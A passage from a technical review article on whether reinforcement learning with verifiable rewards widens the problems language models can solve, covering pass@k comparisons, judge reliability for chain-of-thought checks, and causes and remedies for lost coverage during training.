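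That conclusion is too broad for a test on two problems. A larger sample would not fix another weakness: perplexity averages over tokens, so a few crucial steps may barely affect it. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives ten decisive tokens a probability of 0.001 each and the other 990 a probability of 0.9 each. The perplexity is about 1.19, lower than the 1.25 of a response whose tokens all have a probability of 0.8. Yet the ten decisive tokens together have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so the base model would in practice never produce them all. A trained model can also lower its perplexity by restating the question or adding routine explanation. The perplexity result makes it unlikely that RL taught the model a very different style of reasoning, but it is weak evidence about whether a response contained a rare combination of steps.

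### Six algorithms and several changes to training

To test whether a fault in one RL algorithm had produced all these results, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on the same Omni-MATH problems, using eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute advantages. RLOO, for example, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, while ReMax compares it with the reward for the response the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. DAPO discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and samples more to replace them, so it needed three to six times as many samples per batch.

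To compare them, the study defines a sampling-efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. The gap would be zero if the trained model solved as many problems with one attempt at each as the base model solves with 256. The table gives results after 150 steps, with the gap calculated from the published scores.

| Algorithm | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | Gap on test problems | MATH500, pass@256 |
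|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 45.3 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 41.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 41.1 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 42.6 | 96.4 |

All six algorithms left a gap of more than 40 points on the test problems, and even the best closed less than a third of the original gap. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that current algorithms are far from using what the base model can already do. However, the gap varied with the problems, from about 36 to 43 points on the training problems to only 21 to 23 on MATH500. The base model's pass@256 is also not a firm upper limit, since it would rise with more attempts and may include some lucky answers.

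The same scores complicate the claim that RL narrows coverage. At k = 256, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ beat the base model by one to five of the 821 test problems, and all six RL models beat it by one to six of the 500 problems in MATH500. The base model might have overtaken them with more attempts. These differences are too small to show that RL expanded coverage, but they do show that a model can more than double its single-attempt accuracy with almost no change in the share of problems it can solve. The larger losses came with longer training. In a later abstract, Yue and colleagues write that coverage "often narrows" as training goes on.

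The researchers also tried three changes that might have protected coverage:

- **A KL penalty.** They added a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, for moving away from the starting model. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This is surprising, because a model held closer to its starting point should keep more of its variety. The study does not explain the result.
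- **More rollouts.** With 32 rollouts per question instead of 8, pass@k at large k improved slightly, though the base model still overtook the trained one. The larger groups cost more computation, so the researchers stopped this run after 220 steps, before it had converged. Since coverage tended to fall with training, the early stop may account for some of the improvement.
- **Matched entropy.** The trained model's output was less varied than the base model's, so the researchers raised its temperature until the two had about the same entropy. On AMC 2023 this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

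The entropy result suggests that training reduced more than the randomness of the model's word choice. Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more probable, whether or not it begins a useful approach, so it cannot selectively restore a line of reasoning that training has made rare.

### Comparison with distillation

The study also tested whether distillation could raise pass@k at large k, because RL's failure to do so would mean little if no kind of training could. It compared the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an instruction-tuned version, and Oat-Zero, which other researchers had trained from the same base model with RL. The distilled model stayed well above the base model along the entire pass@k curve.

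This shows that the test can detect expanded coverage in a model of this size. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds reasoning patterns from the teacher, while RL is limited to what the student already has. But the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, began from a far larger base model and had also gone through RL, so the curve can't show whether the added patterns came from the teacher's pretraining or its RL. Later work on distillation and SFT examines more closely what models gain from training on supplied solutions.

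### Why the prior might confine the search

The researchers contrast their results with Go, where RL has found strategies that surprised experts. They cite the 37th move of a game that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016. In their conference talk, they put the number of possibilities in Go at about 10⁷⁶⁸, compared with 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a language model's responses. Random search through a space that large would almost never produce a correct solution, so RL would have nothing to reward. Pretraining solves this problem by making sensible responses likely.

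On this account, the same prior also limits exploration. The model explores only by sampling tokens from its own distribution, so nearly everything it tries resembles what it would have written anyway. Responses that depart far from the prior are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training makes them even rarer. Giving a reward only at the end makes exploration harder still, because a promising new idea followed by a mistake scores the same as gibberish.

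The explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it directly. The comparison with Go is also less clear-cut than it seems, because the version of AlphaGo that played the famous move had first learned from human games. Only its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from scratch. A prior learned from people therefore does not by itself prevent RL from finding something new.

How much RL can find also depends on how many responses it samples. Yue and colleagues estimate that RL drawing millions of samples might find a correct answer that appears once in 10,000 or 100,000 responses, but almost certainly not one that appears once in ten billion. Their 450-step run drew about 460,000 rollouts. An answer that appears once in 100,000 responses would be expected to appear fewer than five times in that run, so by their estimate it was too small to be a strong test of what RL can discover.

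Asked whether the study shows that RL can't take reasoning beyond the base model, the researchers answer, "we're not making such a strong claim," and say that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. They suggest that RL might go further with better exploration, rewards for intermediate steps, or tasks in which a model uses tools and responds to what happens. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2025) made the study a runner-up for its best paper award. The selection committee stated the finding more strongly, writing that RLVR "optimizes within, rather than beyond, the base distribution".

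By the time of the conference, the researchers had extended the comparison to a much stronger model, Magistral Medium, which Mistral had trained purely with RLVR. They called the experiment preliminary and reported that their conclusion still held. They had also said they were comparing DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that base model using only RL. That comparison would test the result on a far larger training run.

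## Whether pass@k is a fair test

The crossing curves of Yue and colleagues are based on pass@k, which measures whether a model reaches the right answer, not how. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem but has a 1% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt. Over 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of guessing correctly at least once. If RL then replaces these scattered guesses with one consistent wrong answer, the trained model will fail every time. RL will seem to have made the problem unsolvable, although neither model could solve it.

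### Lucky answers

Luck probably helps starting models more than RL-trained ones, because their final answers vary more. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question from DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained model, and from its starting model. The entropy of the final answers fell from 1.61 before RL to 0.61 after it, roughly equivalent to going from five equally likely answers to two.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case, a set of probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. The starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among the 30 values would get almost 99% of the problems right within 128 attempts.

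One proposed alternative is Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 256, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1.2%, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model ever solves a problem, even rarely. On probability problems unlike those used in training, the starting model did well at thresholds below 1%, but its score dropped sharply at 2.5%.

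However, a threshold removes rare valid solutions along with lucky ones. Sharpening makes rare successes more frequent, so a trained model will tend to beat the base model at higher thresholds even if RL taught it nothing new. Cover@τ is a good measure of reliability, but it can't show whether RL only reweights behaviors already present in the base model.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

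In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude lucky answers. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts a response as a success only if its final answer is correct and a second language model, the judge, approves its chain of thought. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c counts only responses that pass both checks.

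The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers instructed it to look for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts, even when the final answer was right. It judged each solution three times, and the researchers reported results under three rules for accepting a solution, which required at least one approval, a majority or all three.

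They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up and sometimes moved ahead, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff.

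The other three benchmarks gave less support. The base model could already solve most problems in MATH-500 and AMC 2023 with enough attempts, so RL made little difference there. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because that benchmark contains many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems all had whole-number answers. The evidence for wider coverage in mathematics therefore comes from 60 AIME problems.

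In an earlier version of their paper, Wen and colleagues (2025) include a response that shows why they distrust final answers. The task was to find the largest number that is less than the squared diagonal BD² of every rhombus whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square, which would make BD² 960. It then used the wrong coordinates for a corner, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer. The judge flagged both errors.

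Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's responses contain valid reasoning. If valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, the average reward is 0.26. In a large group of samples, GRPO then gives valid responses an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36, so valid reasoning becomes more common. This argument concerns reasoning that the model already samples, so it is compatible with pure reweighting.

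The effect stops for a question once every rollout ends in the right answer, because all advantages are then zero and flawed reasoning no longer loses probability. After 400 steps of a run by Wen and colleagues using the DAPO recipe, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time. On the median of these questions, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers.

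The AIME results seem to conflict with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found valid reasoning for most of the hardest problems their base models solved, including 24 of 25 in GSM8K. The choice of problems may explain part of the difference, since the hand checks did not cover AIME 2025, where Wen and colleagues found the widest gap.

Programming tests need no judge because lucky guesses are rare, but their results disagree too. Yue and colleagues saw starting models overtake trained ones on code, but Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a lead over its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues tested the same pair with 2,048 attempts and found no lead. The trained model solved 62.5% of version 5, compared with 62.8% for the starting model, and 63.4% of version 6, compared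 with 64.1%. The extra attempts may have closed the gap, or the two groups may have used different settings.

### How reliable the judge is

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested the judge by damaging good solutions. The researchers took 720 solutions with correct answers, written by two recent Qwen models, and made four altered copies of each. The table shows the percentage that each of three judges accepted by majority vote. Wen and colleagues used the first judge.

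| Version of the solution | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number changed in the middle | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 87 | 92 | 85 |
| Only the final answer changed | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Correct answer replaced everywhere by the same wrong number | 62 | 54 | 25 |

None of the judges detected a changed number in the middle of a solution. The two larger judges usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. They seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree. The judge used by Wen and colleagues also accepted most wrong answers.

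Other tests have found similar weaknesses. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a formal checker rejected a derivation step that left out a necessary rule, but language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the rule themselves. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's o4-mini missed an altered step, it tended to describe the step as following directly from the earlier ones. Fluent reasoning also leads weak judges to overrate wrong answers, according to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026).

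If the judge is biased toward fluent text, it could favor the trained model if RL makes that model's writing more polished. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to write reasoning with errors their judge can't find. They inspected by hand the problems where either model had correct answers but the judge rejected all of them. This supports the judge's rejections, but it would not reveal flawed reasoning that the judge accepted.

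The rejections probably do reflect real flaws in the solutions. The rhombus solution depends on a false assumption, which is much easier to spot than the small changes Taşaltı and colleagues made, usually to a single number. Taşaltı and colleagues also applied CoT-pass@k to Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2026, in three languages, and on a Turkish olympiad. The judge that Wen and colleagues used lowered the model's pass@64 by an average of 21.3 points, and three other judges lowered it by 20.5 to 23.0 points.

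The choice of measure hardly matters for newer models. The average reduction was 19.7 points for four Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 for six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. For the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, it was zero on all four sets. Newer models may reason more soundly when they get the right answer, or they may make mistakes that judges miss. The audit did not include DAPO-Qwen-32B, so it is not evidence for or against the gap between that model and its base.

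### Rare successes, saturated benchmarks and small test sets

Even with a perfect checker, repeated failure only puts an upper bound on a model's success rate s. At 95% confidence, the bound after n independent failures is the value at which (1 − s)ⁿ equals 5%:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 256 failures, the bound is about 1.2%, so the model may still succeed often enough for RL to find a success to reinforce.

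Chance can also make it look as if RL added or removed the ability to solve a problem. Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.4% of attempts both before and after training. Each version then has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. There is a 46% chance that only one version does, which would make the problem count as gained or lost.

New abilities can show up only on problems that the starting model fails. Wu and colleagues allowed 8,192 attempts per problem, and their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved 499 of 500 problems in MATH-500, all 40 in AMC 2023 and all 30 in AIME 2025. After RL, the model could have lost up to 569 problems but gained at most one, so a finding that losses outnumber gains means little on such benchmarks.

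Small test sets add uncertainty. On a 30-problem AIME set, one problem is worth 3.3 points. Larger sets help, but a difference of one or two points can still be due to chance. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the DAPO algorithm, its pass@256 on MATH-500 fell from 96.4% to 95.2% because the model gained 6 problems and lost 12. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four. On Minerva, the same model gained 12 problems and lost 34. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur less than one time in 500.

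### Prompts, temperature and length limits

A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so it may find the right answer but fail to write it in the format the checking program requires. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of the prompt because they might have affected the base model's reasoning. Without them, base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical text, so some of the gain in single-attempt accuracy from RL may come from better formatting. These failures lowered the base models' scores, so they cannot explain why base models outperformed RL-trained models at large k.

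Formatting failures could make RL appear to solve new problems. Wu and colleagues found many such failures on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers. For example, a model asked for the prime factors of 561 might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker accepted only "3 × 11 × 17". The trained model had practiced on these puzzles and generally used the expected format. The researchers clarified the prompts and converted equivalent answers to the same form before counting which problems each model solved.

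Sampling settings can hide solutions too. Both groups used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. Suppose a correct solution needs a token with a probability of 1%, and one other token has the remaining 99%. Under these settings, the model will never choose the 1% token. In their training runs, Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, where that token would appear about once in 100 tries unless a similar cutoff removed it. A test can therefore miss solutions that the model could have sampled during training.

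Limits on response length can lower pass@k because a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as a failure. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens for two Qwen3.5 models on the English AIME 2026, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. RL can lengthen or shorten responses. Wu and colleagues found that average length rose from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens for DAPO-Qwen-32B but fell from 10,422 to 6,479 for ProRL-1.5B. A tight limit would therefore put DAPO-Qwen-32B at a disadvantage against its starting model but give ProRL-1.5B an advantage over its own.

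### What a convincing comparison must report

A convincing comparison should start from a base model, or at least state what training the starting model has had. Both models need the same number of attempts, and the researchers should try several prompts and temperatures with each model. They should also report how they extracted answers and how many responses reached the length limit.

Pass@k curves alone are not enough for a fair test. If researchers also publish the number of correct responses to each problem, readers can count gains and losses separately and estimate the uncertainty in each. Researchers should draw new samples for any problem that only one model solves, and the test should include many problems that the starting model rarely or never solves.

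The reasoning also needs a check that does not depend on the final answer. In some artificial tasks, a program can verify every step. When a language model has to judge the reasoning, Taşaltı and colleagues recommend publishing how it responds to deliberately inserted errors and reporting its scores next to ordinary pass@k under more than one length limit. People should also read a sample of both accepted and rejected responses without knowing which model wrote them.

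## Why training loses problems the starting model could solve

Exact reweighting cannot explain why coverage often falls during RL. Researchers usually measure coverage on problems outside the training set, so apart from bad luck in sampling, the losses they report must come from updates on other problems. They disagree about which updates are responsible, and the remedy depends on the answer.

### Rare correct answers gain less

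*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) investigates the cause using formal theorem proving. The model writes proofs in Lean, whose checker accepts only valid proofs, so lucky answers cannot inflate the results. The starting model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which its developers had already fine-tuned to write proofs. The researchers trained it with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems in one pass, with 32 attempts per theorem, and tested it on 200 others. The trained model solved many more of these than the starting model when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when each had several hundred.

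To see why, the researchers took the correct proofs the model had sampled for the first 800 training theorems, ranked each theorem's proofs by probability under the starting model, and checked which had become more probable by the end of training. The more probable a correct proof was at the start, the more often its probability rose. The rarest correct proofs almost never became more probable, although each had earned the reward. The researchers call this pattern rank bias.

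GRPO's objective does not explain the pattern. It depends on the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, so a 20% increase counts the same for a rare proof as for a common one. He et al. therefore suspect the optimizer, but they do not identify which property of it is responsible. Their measurement could also reflect later training. The 800 theorems made up a twelfth of the run and each came up once, so thousands of later updates on other theorems also changed the probabilities of their proofs. A rare proof may have become more likely when the model was rewarded for it, then lost that gain during later updates.

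Rank bias also appeared in a smaller system, where a two-layer network chose among 128 actions and earned a reward if the action's hidden score was at least 1. After 200 steps of GRPO, the network did better at this task for every number of attempts tested, up to 32. But pass@32 fell when only actions with scores of at least 4 or 5 counted as successes. Training had given the best actions the same reward as many adequate ones, and the likelier actions had presumably crowded out the best.

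If neglect of rare proofs causes the loss, rewarding them more should help. The researchers cut the reward for each correct proof by up to 25%, with the largest cut for the most likely proof in the group. When 31 of 32 proofs are correct, the most likely one then scores below the group's average, so training makes it less likely. They also took two or three optimization steps on each batch instead of one. Once the likely proofs reach the clipping limit, the remaining steps act mainly on the rare ones.

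Both changes raised pass@k at large k. With 32 sampled proofs per theorem, the starting model solved 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems. The model solved 7,860 during training with ordinary GRPO and 8,065 during training with the new reward and two steps per batch. In a larger run with both changes, pass@128 on the 200 test theorems reached 88.8%, compared with 83.1% for the starting model.

These improved runs also used a KL penalty five times as strong as the ordinary run's, which kept the trained model closer to the starting model. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone stopped the decline at large k but raised coverage little above the starting model's, so the further improvement came from the emphasis on rare proofs.

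### Interference between problems

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured how training on some problems changes a model's answers to others. Before training, they sampled four responses from the base model to each of about 40,000 problems. During 500 steps of GRPO, they tracked how each update changed the probabilities of the sampled responses to problems outside the current batch. The correct responses became steadily less probable, which the researchers call negative interference, and the effect of each update on problems outside its batch grew. Averaged over four benchmarks, pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising.

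The researchers also compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run and found that pass@128 had usually fallen further where earlier correct solutions had lost more probability. This correlation is weak evidence of causation because both quantities tend to fall during training. A model can also stop producing its old solution to a problem and still solve it another way.

Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. On the training problems, ordinary language was more accurate at the start, and RL made it more common. On the Minerva benchmark, code had been more accurate, but RL made it less common there too, and accuracy fell on problems previously solved with code. This resembles Liu's mixture of strategies, in which a method that works better on average displaces one that some problems need.

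Two common safeguards may do little to stop this. Clipping limits changes only for responses in the current batch. During training, the share of responses exceeding the limit stayed steady within the batch but rose among older responses outside it. The usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's own responses, so a correct solution that the model has stopped producing barely affects it. Nguyen and colleagues base this argument about the KL penalty on its formula, and their own GRPO runs did not use the penalty. The control run in Lean suggests that a strong enough KL penalty can work. Its coefficient was 0.1, a hundred times the one that failed to protect coverage in Yue and colleagues' work.

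SELF, a remedy from Nguyen and colleagues, reverses the direction of the KL penalty. The reversed penalty averages over the base model's responses, so it grows when any of them becomes improbable under the trained model. SELF also trains only on problems that the model gets wrong when it always picks the most likely token, which keeps easy problems from dominating the updates.

### Exploitation first, exploration later

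Yao and colleagues argue that the narrowing may be only a first stage. They analyze a policy that chooses among several options, such as possible next tokens. If all advantages are measured from the same baseline, their formula for the expected change in the score of option v simplifies to

η · π(v) · (r(v) − r̄),

where η is the learning rate, π(v) is the option's current probability, r(v) is its average reward, and r̄ is the average reward of the whole policy.

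Suppose a common method succeeds 60% of the time, a rare method succeeds 95% of the time, and a bad method never succeeds. If the model uses them 50%, 1% and 49% of the time, its average reward is about 0.31, and the common method's score rises about 23 times as fast as the rare one's. This stage is called exploitation. Once the model uses the common method 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, the average reward is almost 0.60. The common method's success rate is then barely above average, so its score rises more slowly than the rare method's. Further training shifts probability toward the rare method, in a stage called exploration.

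A simulation with three options showed both stages, but the second depends on conditions that real training may not meet. The rare method must earn more reward on average than the common one, since equally reliable methods get the same reward. It must also stay likely enough to appear in rollouts, and updates on other questions could make its probability too low. Yao and colleagues did not follow a language model through both stages in a long training run.

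GRPO-N is a variant of GRPO meant to keep a model's responses varied enough for longer training. It drops updates from above-average responses and only makes below-average responses less likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy collapsed under GRPO, but under GRPO-N it fell at first and then rose above the base model's. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the GRPO model each solved 14 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and the GRPO-N model solved 20.

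On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, pass@256 was 100% for the base model, 90.6% after GRPO and 100% after GRPO-N. Random guessing would find almost every answer in 256 tries, so GRPO's drop mainly shows that the model's answers had become less varied.

### Training that can no longer add coverage

Many updates can barely improve coverage. When a problem's success rate p rises slightly, its chance of being solved within k attempts rises by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 256, this factor is about 256 when p is near zero but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. So if even one of eight rollouts succeeds, the problem is probably already solvable within 256 attempts. More training on it can make the model solve it more reliably, but can hardly raise pass@256 and may harm performance on other problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the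 Lens of Overtraining* calls such updates overtraining.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went to problems the model already solved nearly every time. Between the fifth and the last pass, average single-attempt accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

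The researchers also counted which problems the model gained and lost on three benchmarks with 976 problems in total. The base model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once after two passes, and 38 after 20 passes. By then it had also lost 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, for a net loss of 114. These counts support the researchers' conclusion that a fall in pass@256 does not show that RL added nothing.

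Some of those gains are probably due to chance. Suppose a problem's success rate never changed, and the two models together produced c correct responses in their 512 attempts. The probability that all c came from the trained model is

C(256, c) / C(512, c),

which is 50% for c = 1 and about 3% for c = 5. Of the 38 gained problems, 21 had only one correct response and just three had five or more. By contrast, the base model had produced at least five correct responses to 32 of the 152 lost problems. Chance alone would make gains and losses of the same size about equally common, so the losses are much better established than the gains.

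The trained model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two consecutive checkpoints, which the researchers consider harder to explain by luck. However, a problem with a steady success rate of 0.4% would be solved at both checkpoints in any given pair about 41% of the time. RL may also have made rare solutions more common. The gains are evidence of wider coverage at this budget, but not of new skills.

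The same researchers then trained models only on problems with a chosen number of correct rollouts. Training only on problems with no success in eight tries raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops at higher success rates. This fits the idea that updates on solved problems cause models to lose problems they could solve before training.

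But the experiment varied both the difficulty of the problems and the kind of update, and either could explain the result. Unlike ordinary GRPO, this setup penalized wrong responses even when all eight rollouts failed. Training on those problems only made wrong responses less likely, while training on problems with eight successes only made correct responses more likely. A model can also fail all eight rollouts on a problem it is able to solve. If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing all eight.

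### Which problems drop out

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the combination of higher single-attempt accuracy and lower coverage "pass@k inversion" and traces it to "boundary problems". The base model solves each of these in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so its success rate on each is between about 0.2% and 10%.

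The proposed explanation is that groups of rollouts on these problems often contain no success, which leaves GRPO with no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems raise the probability of the model's usual approaches. If a rare solution becomes too unlikely to be sampled before it has been reinforced enough, GRPO cannot recover it.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH three times with different random seeds. On the boundary problems in a held-out set of 3,000, pass@256 fell by an average of 39 points, and 654 of these problems dropped out of coverage. He then tried a method that first draws eight responses from the base model to each training problem. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO updates. Otherwise, training only penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's responses. This method reduced the number of boundary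 problems that dropped out of coverage to 91.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the other results. Losing 654 problems would mean losing 22% of the 3,000, yet the reported overall pass@256 fell by less than one point. Zhou also lists an average of only 201 lost problems across all difficulty levels, which is impossible if the 654 boundary problems belong to the same set. The average GRPO scores on Omni-MATH, 25.1% for one attempt and 68.3% for 256, also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, even though Zhou trained for 1,000 steps and Yue and colleagues for 150. The size of the effect therefore needs an independent check.

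There is better evidence for the general pattern, which is that RL seems to remove mostly solutions that were already rare. For 120 of the 152 problems lost in the overtraining study, the base model had produced at most four correct responses in 256 attempts at each. The other 32 losses show that RL can remove more common solutions too.

### What the remedies recovered

The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 256 attempts. Standard RL means GRPO, except in the row for boundary gating, where it means REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not normalize rewards within each group.

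| Remedy | Benchmark | Starting model | Standard RL | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | Minerva | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| GRPO-N | AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| AGPO | OlympiadBench | 74.4 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| Boundary gating | Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| Base anchoring | Omni-MATH | 69.1 | 68.3 | 73.0 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. SELF and boundary gating used the same base model on Minerva, but its pass@256 was 66.9% in the SELF study and 80.9% in the gating study. One likely reason is that the gating study counted a response as correct if any boxed answer in it was correct.

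*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Zhu and colleagues that separated the effect of rewarding correct responses from that of penalizing wrong ones. The method penalizes every wrong response, even when every response in the group is wrong. It rewards correct responses more when they are rare in their group, and not at all when every response is correct. On OlympiadBench, its single-attempt accuracy was 38.6%, compared with 37.5% for GRPO.

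Boundary gating, a method from the overtraining study, weights each problem according to an estimate of how much a higher success rate on it would add to coverage. In the main experiments, a problem with no successes in eight rollouts got about three times the weight of a problem with one success, and problems with four or more got zero weight. The method also reduced the weight of correct responses to 0.3.

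Other runs in the same study help separate the effects of the two changes. On Minerva, REINFORCE lowered pass@256 by 8.5 points. Reducing the weight of correct responses, without gating, recovered 5.5 of those points. Stopping that run after five passes instead of 20 recovered another 1.5, and skipping problems with at least six correct rollouts recovered 2.9. Full gating brought coverage back to the base model's level, but single-attempt accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 38.9% without gating. Each method had only one run, so small differences may be noise. Still, the results suggest both the kind of update and the choice of problems matter.

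### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible. Rank bias describes which correct responses gain least, and interference describes how training on one problem harms another. Under the overtraining account, updates on nearly mastered problems keep causing this harm after they stop adding coverage. Problems with rare solutions are most at risk because those solutions start with the least probability. The two-stage account predicts that some of the loss may later reverse.

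The remedies differ in how they handle hard problems. SELF and boundary gating concentrate training on problems the model usually fails, while base anchoring protects such problems from ordinary updates. In one of Zhou's control runs, leaving these problems out of training reduced the drop on boundary problems from 39 points to 12, which suggests that training on the usually failed problems had caused much of the drop. In the overtraining study, however, training only on such problems increased coverage.

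The difference may depend on whether training rewards right responses or penalizes wrong ones. On hard problems, GRPO strongly reinforces the few successes it samples, whereas the overtraining experiment only made wrong responses less likely. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that penalizing a wrong response mainly raises the probability of other likely responses, whether right or wrong, which could make a rare solution even less likely. The results for GRPO-N and AGPO suggest that this harm is usually smaller than the harm from repeatedly reinforcing likely successes. Each remedy in the table either favors penalties over rewards or keeps the model close to its starting point on at least some problems, so the choice of problems may matter less than the remedies' designers suppose.

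An experiment could separate these possibilities by training four copies of the same base model, two on problems it often solves and two on problems it rarely solves. Within each pair, one copy would learn only from correct responses and the other only from wrong ones, with the same number and size of updates and no KL penalty. Researchers would need extra sampling to find enough correct responses to the hard problems. They could then compare the four copies' coverage on held-out problems that the base model rarely solves. If the overtraining account is right, the choice of training problems should affect coverage most. If reinforcing successes is the main cause, both copies trained on correct responses should lose more coverage than those trained on wrong ones.

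To separate rank bias from interference, researchers could measure the probability of a rare correct proof just before and just after the update that rewards it, then again after updates on other theorems. Failing to rise right after the rewarded update would point to rank bias in the update itself, while a later fall would point to interference. Testing the two-stage account requires a training run that continues long after coverage starts to fall, with fresh samples at each checkpoint to see whether the model can solve lost problems again.

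## Longer and larger training runs

Yue and colleagues tracked coverage over a run of 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems. Defenders of RL object that such runs are too short and cover too few kinds of task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, summarizes their argument that enough training on unfamiliar tasks can lead a model to new solutions. They consider mathematics a poor test because base models have already trained on so much of it. If they are right, coverage should grow as training continues, with the largest gains where the starting model is weak.

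A fair test of whether longer RL training does more than reweight existing behaviors needs varied problems as well as a long run. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, later passes through one problem set mostly improved success on those same problems.

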